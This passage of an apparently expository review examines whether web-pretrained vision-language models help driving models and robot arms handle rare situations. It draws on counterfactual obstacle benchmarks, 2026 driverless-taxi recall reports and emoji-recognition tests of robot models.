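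Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on rules about when a drug is unsafe. Changing a detail such as the patient's age or kidney function changes whether the rule applies. The models averaged 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on questions from the counterfactual set. When two paired questions differed in such a detail, the models got both right only 20.0% of the time. They often acknowledged the changed detail in their explanations but gave the same answer.

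The models were better at adding a warning than at dropping one. On average, they were right 58% of the time when a detail made a rule apply and 37% when a detail made it stop applying. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved the most pairs (48.3%), scored 75% and 78% on these two kinds of question. In eight of the nine model families with more than one size, the largest version solved more pairs than the smallest, which is the opposite of what the "stronger priors" claim predicts.

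Hou and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 27B with MedGemma 27B, a version with further medical training. Gemma solved 5.6% of the pairs and MedGemma 23.6%. Both started from the same broad pretraining, so the later training probably explains most of the difference. MedGemma still correctly dropped a warning less than a third of the time.

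## Driving models and hazards in the road

A driving model has to act on what it recognises, often within a second or two. It can fail by not recognising a hazard, or by recognising it and driving on.

### The case for starting from a general model

Developers hope that a driving model built on a general VLM will inherit some understanding of scenes that its driving data never showed.

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) made this argument for EMMA, a research system at Waymo, writing that a general model brings "world knowledge" that ordinary driving logs lack. EMMA is built on a small version of Google's Gemini. It takes in camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions as coordinates, and it outputs the car's next few positions in the same format. The researchers represented the instructions and positions as plain text so that fine-tuning could reuse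 as much as possible of what Gemini had already learned.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of common sense in driving. If an accident blocks the road and the car ahead moves into the oncoming lane, the model should infer that both directions are now sharing that lane and proceed cautiously. SteerVLA uses one VLM to write a detailed driving instruction from the scene and a second to turn the instruction into a path. It beat the previous best systems by 4.77 points on a simulated driving test and by 8.04 points on the test's 11 rare scenarios.

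The larger gain on rare scenarios fits the argument, but it doesn't measure the effect of pretraining, because both parts of SteerVLA started from the same pretrained VLM as SimLingo, the earlier system it builds on. The gain more likely comes from the detailed instructions and from dividing the work between the two parts.

Pretraining helped EMMA a little on nuScenes, a public collection of mostly ordinary driving. Hwang and colleagues trained one version from scratch, and its predicted positions over the next three seconds were off by 0.37 m on average, compared with 0.32 m for the version that started from Gemini. But a simple network that mainly extrapolates from the car's own recent motion had an average error of 0.35 m on the same test, so a low error there requires little understanding of the scene. None of the rare-scene tests cited here compares a pretrained model with one trained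 from scratch.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

A year later, another Waymo team released a test set of unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of scenes such as construction zones, animals on the road, a falling scooter and a flock of birds. To show how rare these scenes are, the team ran its selection process on 6.4 million miles of driving. An automatic filter kept about 0.1% of it, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total.

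Many rare scenes have more than one reasonable response, so comparing a model's plan with what the car did would penalise good alternatives. Xu and colleagues instead had experts choose three possible five-second paths for each scene and mark each out of 10. A path loses two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, one point for needless braking or inefficiency, and further points if several problems occur together. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

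The rater score depends on how close the model's plan comes to a rated path after three seconds and after five. For each path,

score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

where s is the experts' mark and r is the plan's error divided by the error allowed. The researchers calculate r separately for distance along the road and distance to the side, and use the larger value. At 40 km/h or more, the plan can be 4 m too far forward or back and 1 m too far to the side at three seconds. At five seconds, the limits are 7.2 m and 1.8 m. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace.

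If a plan follows a path marked 10 but is 4.8 m too far forward at three seconds, r is 1.2 and the score is 6.3. The model gets the best score from the three paths, averaged over the two times, and any result below 4 is raised to 4.

A high average shows that a model usually chooses roughly the manoeuvre that experts preferred, but not that the car would avoid a collision, because the formula doesn't include collisions. If the best path from 40 km/h stops 2 m short of a pedestrian, a plan that goes 3 m further would hit the pedestrian and could still get full marks. The minimum score of 4 also limits how much the worst mistakes lower the average. A model that made a disastrous choice in one scene out of 20 and scored 8 in the rest would average 7.8.

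Scores on the first leaderboard were close. Three systems built on language models scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, and two built on another kind of path generator scored 7.72 and 7.78. A small model with no language component scored 7.54, slightly better than Waymo's baseline, a simplified EMMA. The leader, Poutine, used the rater score as its reward in reinforcement learning, and the systems also differed in their training data, so the ranking is weak evidence that general knowledge explains the differences in score.

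By October 2026, the best published score was 8.135. Seo and Joa (2026) reached it in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* with a modified version of Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA. SimWAM, a smaller system, had scored 7.84. Both systems were also tested more directly on whether they stop for something in their path.

### Putting a pedestrian in front of the car

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) starts with real recordings of cars travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. It uses 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset. Each recording shows where the car went next, so the researchers knew where an obstacle would block it.

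The researchers placed a computer-generated object at the point that the car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. The object was a standing pedestrian, a stationary car, or a pedestrian who walked across the road and reached that point at the same moment as the bumper. They drew it into the camera views and earlier frames that should show it, matched the lighting and the lens, and hid any part of it that a real object would block. Apart from the object and its shadow, every pixel stayed the same.

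Each edited scene and its original form a counterfactual pair. The model plans a path for both, and the researchers check both plans against the edited scene:

gain = share of plans that are safe when the model sees the object − share that are safe when it doesn't

The subtraction removes plans that would have missed the object anyway, for example because the car was about to turn or slow down. A plan counts as safe if it causes no collision in the next four seconds and, where a map is available, keeps the car on the road.

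In NVIDIA scenes with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 2.3% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were safe when the pedestrian was absent from its input and 38.0% were safe when the pedestrian was visible, a gain of 35.7 points. This was the best result in the test, but 62% of the plans made with the pedestrian visible were still unsafe.

Most of these collisions were easy to avoid. A car that would reach an object in t seconds at a steady speed v can stop just in time by braking at a constant v/(2t). At 30 km/h with two seconds' warning, that is about 2.1 m/s², roughly a quarter of the hardest a car can brake on a dry road.

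The test covered four VLAs and two "world-action models", which start from a model pretrained to generate video. The table gives the gain in percentage points for objects two seconds ahead.

| Model | Source of scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
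| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM (video) | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM (video) | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The Alpamayo models' NAVSIM results probably understate what they can do, because those scenes have fewer camera views and more widely spaced frames than the models are designed to take as input. The other four models were trained on NAVSIM data, so this caveat doesn't apply to them. They reacted more to cars than to pedestrians, perhaps because drivers often stop behind cars but very rarely have to stop for people standing in the lane.

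Braking can make a collision less severe even when it doesn't prevent it. These four models lowered the average speed at contact by less than 2 km/h, while the Alpamayo models lowered it by up to about 10 km/h. In 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's plan moved by less than 5 cm on average.

The rater score doesn't fully reflect how well a model avoids hazards. SimWAM scored 7.84 on Waymo's rare scenes but almost never avoided an inserted pedestrian, though the two results may come from differently trained versions of the model.

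### Could the editing explain the failures?

Theodoridis and colleagues ran a standard object detector on the edited pictures, and it found the inserted object 99.3% of the time. The objects were therefore recognisable, but the driving models might still have ignored them because they looked fake.

A test with unedited pictures is more convincing. The researchers chose 308 real scenes in which a slow-moving car had a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead of it, and changed only the speed reported to the model, so that the car seemed to be heading for a collision. This works for ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM because they see just one frame, which doesn't show how fast the car is moving. When the collision was a second or less away, none of the models produced a safe plan. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, and at two seconds, 23% to 29% were.

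These three models also see only one frame, so they can't tell from the picture whether a pedestrian is walking or standing. This might excuse some of their failures with crossing pedestrians, but not those with standing ones.

The remaining objection is that ReactBench-AD scores a single plan, while a real car makes a new one several times a second. A model that brakes too little in one plan might brake harder in the next, and the benchmark would not detect it.

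### Recognising a hazard and driving on

Before planning a path, the two Alpamayo models write a short explanation of what the car should do. The explanation makes it possible to check whether the models noticed the object.

The models often failed to identify stationary cars as stationary. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in 33% of the NVIDIA scenes, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5's output usually said to keep a distance, as if the car ahead were moving. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect a bias from training, since the vehicle ahead is usually moving in ordinary traffic. The models receive only 0.3 seconds of video, which provides little evidence to correct that bias.

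Pedestrians produced a different failure. In the great majority of scenes, both models mentioned the pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, then planned too little braking. This is the clearest gap so far between recognizing a hazard and acting on it, and researchers have reported similar gaps in robot arms. Alpamayo 2 wrote that the standing pedestrian was in the lane 56% of the time, close to Alpamayo 1.5's 60%. But by the end of the four seconds, it had slowed by only 7.7 km/h relative to its original plan, compared with 13.0 km/h for the older model.

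The design of the Alpamayo models makes such a gap possible. A VLM reads the images and writes the explanation, and then a separate network called the action expert produces the path. The action expert can use the VLM's internal record of both the images and the explanation, but nothing forces it to follow the explanation.

To test how much the explanation matters, Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the explanations between the two scenes in a pair, so the expert received images of the blocked road with the explanation written for the clear road, or the reverse. Images showing the object improved safety more than an instruction to stop for it. When the object was visible, the matching explanation also made the plans safer, so the models' own reasoning had some effect.

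The researchers also replaced the explanation with an order to come to a full stop immediately. This lowered Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half of the scenes. No replacement text changed Alpamayo 2's collision rate by more than 2.6 points.

Seo and Joa's results also suggest that the explanation has a limited effect. In a driving simulator, the ordinary Alpamayo 1.5 completed 252 of 300 scenes without causing a collision or leaving the road. With the explanation hidden from the action expert, it completed 243. They ran each scene only once, so this small difference may be partly chance.

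### What the plan follows instead

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo 1.5 more closely in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They built matching pairs of simulated scenes, one with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead and one without. The model's planned paths entered the obstacle's space 58.1% of the time at six sites and 65.0% of the time at six new ones.

They then trained a linear probe, like the one used on pictures of animals' legs, to detect the obstacle from the model's internal record of the images. The probe separated blocked roads from clear ones almost perfectly. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model produced plans that ran into it. Many of the plans at 8 m included heavy braking, but too late.

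The plans depended mainly on the car's recent speed. Cercola and colleagues removed one kind of input at a time and measured how far the planned positions moved forward or back. Removing the record of the car's motion shifted them roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras, and swapping the written explanation had the smallest effect. Some of this is expected, because a car's current speed largely determines where it can be a second later. But an obstacle ahead had little effect on the plans, when it should also have had a large one.

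In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, but it does show that the explanation can change a lot while the plan barely changes.

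Cercola and colleagues also let the model keep replanning as it approached an obstacle, which answers the main objection to scoring a single plan. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in simulated versions of 24 real scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² at the critical moments would have been enough to avoid a collision.

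In a stricter version, a vehicle already in the scene stopped. Across 24 cases where the car had to brake to avoid a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the vehicle in 13 of them. So replanning didn't solve the problem, at least in simulation.

The researchers found a similar failure in an older model, Senna, which gives its driving decisions in words. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with a stopped vehicle in the way and in 12% of scenes without one, even though it often described the vehicle when there was one.

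### Better ordinary driving and weaker reactions

ReCogDrive's developers released a version of the model from each stage of its training, so Theodoridis and colleagues could see when its reactions weakened. The developers first fine-tuned a VLM on a range of driving tasks, then trained it to imitate human drivers, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise its NAVSIM score, which rewards progress and comfort as well as safety.

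The table shows the gain for objects two seconds ahead when the car was travelling below 20 km/h. At higher speeds, the gain was close to zero at every stage.

| ReCogDrive after | NAVSIM score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving-task fine-tuning | 84.1 | +2.4 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| Imitation | 86.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +3.3 |

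As the ordinary driving score rose, the model became less likely to avoid an obstacle. SimWAM showed the same pattern over its last two stages, where the gain for stationary cars fell from 6.1 to 4.1 points. The largest drop in ReCogDrive is hard to interpret because, between the first two stages, its developers also changed the part that produces the path. The later drops are smaller but don't have this problem.

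This resembles the loss of robustness in CLIP models after fine-tuning on a small set of pictures. If general knowledge helped ReCogDrive react to obstacles, training on ordinary driving may have weakened that ability. But even the earliest version in the table rarely avoided the obstacles, and it had already trained on driving. The results therefore show that the later training did harm, but they don't show how well the pretrained model could have reacted before any driving data.

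A likely reason for the weak reactions is that driving data contain few emergency stops. Human drivers usually slow down early enough to avoid them, so a model trained to imitate those drivers gets almost no examples of braking hard for something directly ahead.

Reinforcement learning can't easily fill this gap. ReCogDrive's version makes several plans for the same scene and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every plan gets the same reward, the model learns nothing. Theodoridis and colleagues tried this with the imitation-trained model on 300 edited scenes, making 32 plans for each. Only 26.3% of the groups had any difference in reward, and only 1.3% contained a safe plan that training would have strengthened, including none of the groups for scenes with stationary cars.

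### Teaching the model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues therefore showed the model what braking looks like. They took the path that the car had really driven, kept its shape and changed only the speed, so that the car would stop 1 m before the inserted object. For a starting speed v and a distance d to the stopping point, the required braking is

a = min(v² / 2d, 8 m/s²)

and the distance travelled after t seconds is vt − ½at² until the car stops. At 30 km/h with 12 m available, a is about 2.9 m/s² and the car stops in just under three seconds. The limit of 8 m/s² is about the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. Where even that wasn't enough, the example still taught the model to slow down as much as possible.

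If every edited picture had required braking, the model could have learned to brake whenever it detected signs of editing. To prevent this, the researchers added an equal number of scenes with the same objects beside the car's path, where the car should drive on. The remaining third of the training examples were ordinary, unedited scenes.

They trained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, for just 276 steps, and left the VLM unchanged. Averaged over the three objects and all four warning times, the gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model rarely became more cautious on clear roads, and its plans in the original scenes were at least 20% shorter only 0.9% of the time.

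The new behaviour also carried over to objects that were not in this training. With a camel, horse, cow, deer or sheep standing in the road, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In the 308 real scenes with a false speed, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable, because the average includes cases with only half a second to react.

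The VLM didn't change, so it must already have supplied some information about whether the road was blocked, even when the obstacle was a camel. The part that produces the path had not learned to use that information to brake hard.

This fits the developers' hope that a general model helps the system understand unusual scenes. But ReCogDrive's VLM had also trained on driving before this experiment, and a model may not need web knowledge to recognise that something large is in the way. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same braking training to a model without broad pretraining and see whether it also stopped for animals.

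### Steering the plan without retraining

Cercola and colleagues got Alpamayo 1.5 to brake without changing any of its weights. Its action expert starts with random noise and refines it into a path over several steps. At each step they added a correction:

new path = current path + usual refinement − η × (gradient of a penalty)

The penalty grows as the planned path goes further past a safe stopping point. The distance to that point is the distance to the obstacle minus the sum of half the obstacle's length, the length of the front of the car and a small buffer. The correction pushes the path back towards the stopping point, with a strength set by η.

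The share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% when its exact position was supplied from outside the model. All the remaining cases involved obstacles 8 m away, where some vehicles left too little room to stop. In the simulated drives where a real vehicle stopped ahead, collisions fell from 13 in 24 to none.

This shows that the action expert can produce a safe stop when something makes it do so, but not that the whole system would work on the road. The correction was always on in these tests, and no real car has perfect information about every obstacle.

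The researchers then tried to use a small network to extract the obstacle's position from the VLM's own internal representation of the images. On new sites in the same simulator, this cut the share of plans that ran into the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, without shortening plans on clear roads. The network stopped working in a simulator with more realistic images. After retraining on those images, it could detect vehicles again but had trouble distinguishing stopped vehicles from those moving normally, so a car that relied on it might brake for ordinary traffic.

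### Endless scenes and a short list of actions

Theodoridis and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the animal results. Rare scenes vary endlessly, but they require only a few actions, such as emergency braking. Developers could therefore teach each action directly and rely on the pretrained model to recognise the situations that need it.

This is plausible for solid objects in the road. ReCogDrive learned to brake from edited pictures of people and cars, then also braked for animals and real vehicles. If the same held for other actions, developers would need far fewer examples because they wouldn't have to collect every kind of rare scene.

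So far, though, the evidence covers only braking, and the choice of when to brake was easy because anything in the car's path in the training scenes was a reason to stop. None of the scenes had something harmless in the path, such as steam or a plastic bag, so the model may have learned to brake for those too, and braking hard unnecessarily can also cause an accident.

Choosing the right action may take more understanding than this test required. In some of Waymo's rare scenes, the best response is to steer around the obstacle, and in others it may be to leave the road slightly. A flooded lane or a cloud of smoke contains no solid object. A car could be able to stop and still fail to recognise that it should. This is part of a wider dispute about how far knowledge of the world leads to right action.

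### Recalls of driverless taxis in 2026

Driverless taxis have encountered several such situations on public roads. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update is enough to fix it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area.

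Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Its update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. All the affected cars had the update by June 29.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, issued a recall after a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on June 20 an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote operator. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles.

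An earlier Waymo recall looks more like a gap between recognising a hazard and acting on it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. These cars resemble Alpamayo only in their behaviour, because a car can detect water and fail to stop for many reasons, including a badly chosen limit on water depth.

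These events show that self-driving cars in commercial use still have trouble with rare scenes, and the events may be part of a broader problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car-safety official had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers.

We can't tell from the construction-zone and smoke reports whether broad pretraining helped or hurt. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both, and neither company explains how it trained the software. Waymo doesn't say in its report whether the VLM it uses to interpret unusual scenes gave a warning or played any part. The fault could equally lie in a map, a hand-written rule or the way the software ranks competing dangers.

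Even a full technical explanation would not show how the same car would have behaved with a model trained only on driving data, and that comparison is needed to judge the effect of broad pretraining. Recall reports also record only failures, so if general knowledge helped a car recognise and avoid a fire or a closed road, the event would probably never appear in one.

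## Robot arms asked about things absent from robot data

A robot arm in a home would have to handle thousands of different objects. Developers usually collect training data by having a person steer the arm through each task, which is slow and expensive. The web has pictures and descriptions of nearly everything the arm might encounter, but little information about how the arm should move. Developers therefore hope that a model can use web data to learn what objects are and a modest number of demonstrations to learn how to handle them.

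### RT-2 and its fixed set of movements

Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) made widely known the idea that web knowledge can reach a robot's movements. It took vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters and trained them to write movements as text. It divided each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper travels to one side, into 256 steps. A whole movement became a short string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which a language model can produce in the same way as a sentence.

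The demonstrations came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. On the kinds of task in those demonstrations, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot data. RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1 with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The researchers also gave instructions that depended on things missing from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a Coke can to the person with glasses. The best version of RT-2 succeeded on these more than three times as often as RT-1.

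RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, so its size could explain some of the gap. Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 from scratch on the robot data, and it performed very poorly. This shows that a model of that size needs pretraining. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of web knowledge, because a network that large would probably struggle to learn anything from so few demonstrations.

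In a more informative comparison, they fine-tuned one pretrained model on robot data alone and another on a mixture of robot data and the original web data. The second method, which they call co-fine-tuning, gave better results in unfamiliar situations at both model sizes they tried. They think it kept the model from forgetting concepts it had learned in pretraining.

Web data didn't give RT-2 any new movements. Brohan and colleagues write that its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data, and that it only learned to use them in new ways. *Speaking robot*, Google's public announcement, says RT-2 has "an idea of how to throw away the trash" although nobody had trained it to do that. Both statements can be true if throwing something away only takes picking it up and putting it down somewhere else, which the robots had practised many times. That explanation wouldn't cover a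 task that needed an unfamiliar grip or twist.

### Blind trials at Toyota

A model can also have broad experience of controlling robots. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether this helps in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, roughly two-thirds of them from public collections covering many kinds of robot. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on a single task and compared it with a model of the same design trained from scratch on that task.

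The study included 1,800 real-world trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. In the real-world trials, each model attempted each task 50 times. The models took turns in random order, and the robot's operator didn't know which one was in control. A picture laid over the camera view helped the operator return every object to the same starting place.

Such care is unusual in robotics, and it matters because chance can easily look like progress. The researchers calculate in their project summary that 50 attempts usually leave an uncertainty range 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they suspect that many robotics papers report results that are just noise.

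On 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the pretrained and fine-tuned models did clearly better than the model trained from scratch on 3 under ordinary conditions, and on 10 when the researchers changed the conditions from those in training. The model trained from scratch did better on one task in each set of conditions. On one of these, turning a cup upside down, the pretrained robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

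The researchers also chose five long real-world tasks unlike anything in the pretraining data, including slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. On four of them, the pretrained models got significantly further than models trained from scratch. When setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model given only 15% of the task's demonstrations got further than a model trained from scratch on all of them. Across five new simulated tasks, pretrained models needed less than 30% of the data to match models trained from scratch. According to the project summary, pretrained models need three to five times less data in settings where they must cope with changing surroundings.

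More varied pretraining also helped more. When the models had only 15% of the task data, they made more progress with each expansion of the pretraining data, from a quarter of the institute's own tasks to half, then to all of them, and then to all of them plus the public data from other robots.

All these gains depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the pretrained models did not consistently beat those trained from scratch. Barreiros and colleagues think this is partly because the models were poor at following language instructions. After the trials, they also found an error in how they had scaled the pretraining data, which may have hurt the models' performance.

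This is the strongest controlled evidence that training on broad data helps robots, but the variety was in robot demonstrations. It shows that varied practice makes new movements easier to learn. It can't show whether pictures and text from the web would do the same, and RT-2's results suggest they wouldn't.

### Placing a cube on the right emoji

To measure what a robot retains from web data, researchers need a task where the movement is easy and the knowledge is missing from robot data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a task, GrinningFace, in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* A simulated arm has to pick up a cube and place it on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. Emojis are common on the web, but fewer than 5% of the things they depict appear in the task descriptions of the study's robot dataset.

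They trained a VLA of a common design on 913,000 recorded robot movements, then fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations with 100 emojis. For the main test they used 100 other emojis. They split the result into two parts:

overall success = execution × recognition

With the same sets of emojis as in the demonstrations, the robot arm put the cube on a card in 91.0% of attempts (execution), and it was the right card in 79.2% of those (recognition). Overall success was therefore 0.910 × 0.792, or about 72%. With new emojis, execution was slightly higher at 93.6%, but recognition was only 45.2%, so overall success fell to about 42%. The whole drop came from choosing the wrong card.

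Even 45.2% overstates what the model knows, because an arm that ignored the instruction would choose the right card a third of the time. If the model knows a share k of the emojis and guesses among the three cards for the rest, then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.452, so k is about 18%. The VLM inside the robot model did far better before its robot training. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to describe three emojis and matched its descriptions to the official name of one of them, it was right 89% of the time with the new emojis, or about 84% after the same correction for guessing. The two tests aren't identical, but the drop is too large for that to explain.

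The arm moved competently but to the wrong place. This is the reverse of the failure in the driving models, which named a hazard but didn't brake.

### Ways to protect what the model knew

The most obvious suspect is full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction to them:

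W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table of numbers and A is a short, wide one. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 64,000, so there is much less room to overwrite what the model has learned.

In GrinningFace, using LoRA just for the final fine-tuning improved recognition only slightly. Training only the component that produces the movements also helped a little with new emojis, but made the arm worse on familiar ones. The earlier training on the large robot dataset had probably caused most of the loss in recognition.

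Zhang and colleagues therefore tried protecting the VLM earlier. In one version they skipped the large robot dataset and fine-tuned the original VLM directly, and in another they used LoRA throughout. With LoRA, recognition was above 90% in both versions. But these models needed about 20,000 training steps to learn to pick up and put down a cube, while the ordinary model needed 2,000 to 5,000. Harder movements would presumably take far longer.

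Co-training avoids this trade-off by mixing other tasks into the robot training. In GrinningFace, training the model to name emojis printed on cards in the robot's own scene greatly improved recognition, but training it to name plain emoji images made no difference. The successful task closely resembles the test, so the result doesn't show that co-training on general web images would work as well.

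Another method has the model predict a compact code for the overall movement (a "latent action") alongside the exact motor commands. This was intended to keep the VLM focused on the goal of the movement.

The main methods were checked on a real robot arm, which only had to touch the right emoji out of several and close its gripper. All the emojis were new.

| Training method | Reached any emoji | Chose the right one |
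|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| VLM kept away from the large robot dataset | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Co-training on printed emojis | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Movements as discrete tokens | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Latent actions | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Thirty attempts are too few to tell whether co-training or latent actions worked better, but both clearly beat ordinary training, which did little better than guessing. Writing movements as discrete tokens, as RT-2 does, was not enough by itself to prevent this poor performance.

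### Good general models and good robot models

If a robot inherits its knowledge from a VLM, a better VLM should make a better robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*VLM4VLA*, 2026) tested this with nine VLMs, entirely in simulation. They gave each VLM the same small component for producing movements, which added less than 1% to its parameters, and trained them all on the same robot data.

The table shows the average number of tasks the robot completed in Calvin, a simulator where it has to complete up to five in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours.

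| Model | Pretrained, all parts trained further | Pretrained, vision part frozen | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 1.13 |

Pretraining greatly improved performance. On Simpler, a second simulator, the same three models averaged 50% success with pretraining and 16% without it. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for a newer Qwen model, whose success rate across three simulated benchmarks was 26 to 29 percentage points lower when it was trained from scratch. As with RT-2, these comparisons may exaggerate the benefit, because the models without pretraining have billions of parameters and learn from robot data alone. A smaller network trained on the same data might do better.

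General ability was a much less reliable guide. On Calvin, the VLMs that scored higher on ordinary questions about pictures also controlled the robot better, but there was no apparent relationship on Simpler or Libero, the third simulator. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin but first on Simpler with 60.4%, while a Qwen model about 18 times its size scored 44.8%. With only nine models, one or two odd results can hide a relationship, so these results are better evidence that test scores are a poor way to choose a VLM than that general ability doesn't help.

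Extra training on robot-related questions didn't improve robot control either. After such training, one Qwen model became about 20% better at pointing to a described location in a picture, but slightly worse at controlling the robot. Training on other datasets about distances, sizes and planning had the same result.

The researchers then froze parts of the VLMs during robot training. Freezing the vision encoder hurt performance badly. PaliGemma did worse on Calvin with its pretrained vision encoder frozen than when it was trained from scratch. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, made almost no difference.

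Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision, rather than language, is the main bottleneck. Their evidence about vision is good, but their evidence about language is weaker, because the tests froze only the word embeddings, which are the language model's input layer, and the rest of the model kept learning. The tests don't show how well a robot would do with the whole language model frozen.

The researchers also tested whether the vision encoders did poorly only because they had seen few simulated scenes. They first trained a Qwen model to predict arm movements from real photographs, then froze its vision encoder while training the robot model. Success on Simpler was 45.7% when the encoder had been free to learn during the first stage, but 28.0% when it had been frozen then too, about the same as with no first stage at all. The encoder was therefore missing something useful for control, even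 in real pictures. Grasping a mug may depend on details that describing it does not, such as the exact angle of the handle.

So the same weights need to change for the arm to move well but stay unchanged for the robot to recognise unfamiliar things. The GrinningFace results don't contradict those from VLM4VLA, because GrinningFace makes recognition hard and movement easy, while VLM4VLA's tests depend more on movement.

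LoRA may be a reasonable compromise. Lin and colleagues gave a Qwen model some extra training before it learned the final tasks, then tested it on 24 household tasks with a simulated humanoid. Without the extra training, it succeeded 49.5% of the time. Practice at locating objects in pictures raised this to 50.4% with LoRA but lowered it to 45.0% with full fine-tuning, even though the fully fine-tuned model had learned the practice questions better. This resembles what happened with image classifiers, which also lost old skills when fine-tuned on new ones.

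Extra training on robot movements raised success to 54.0% with LoRA and 52.0% with full fine-tuning. The best result, 55.2%, came from training on pictures first and robot movements second, both with LoRA. The differences are modest and depend on the starting model. With PaliGemma 2, a weaker VLM, training to locate objects lowered success on the household tasks even with LoRA, and full fine-tuning lowered it more.

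### Unfamiliar objects and tasks in 2026

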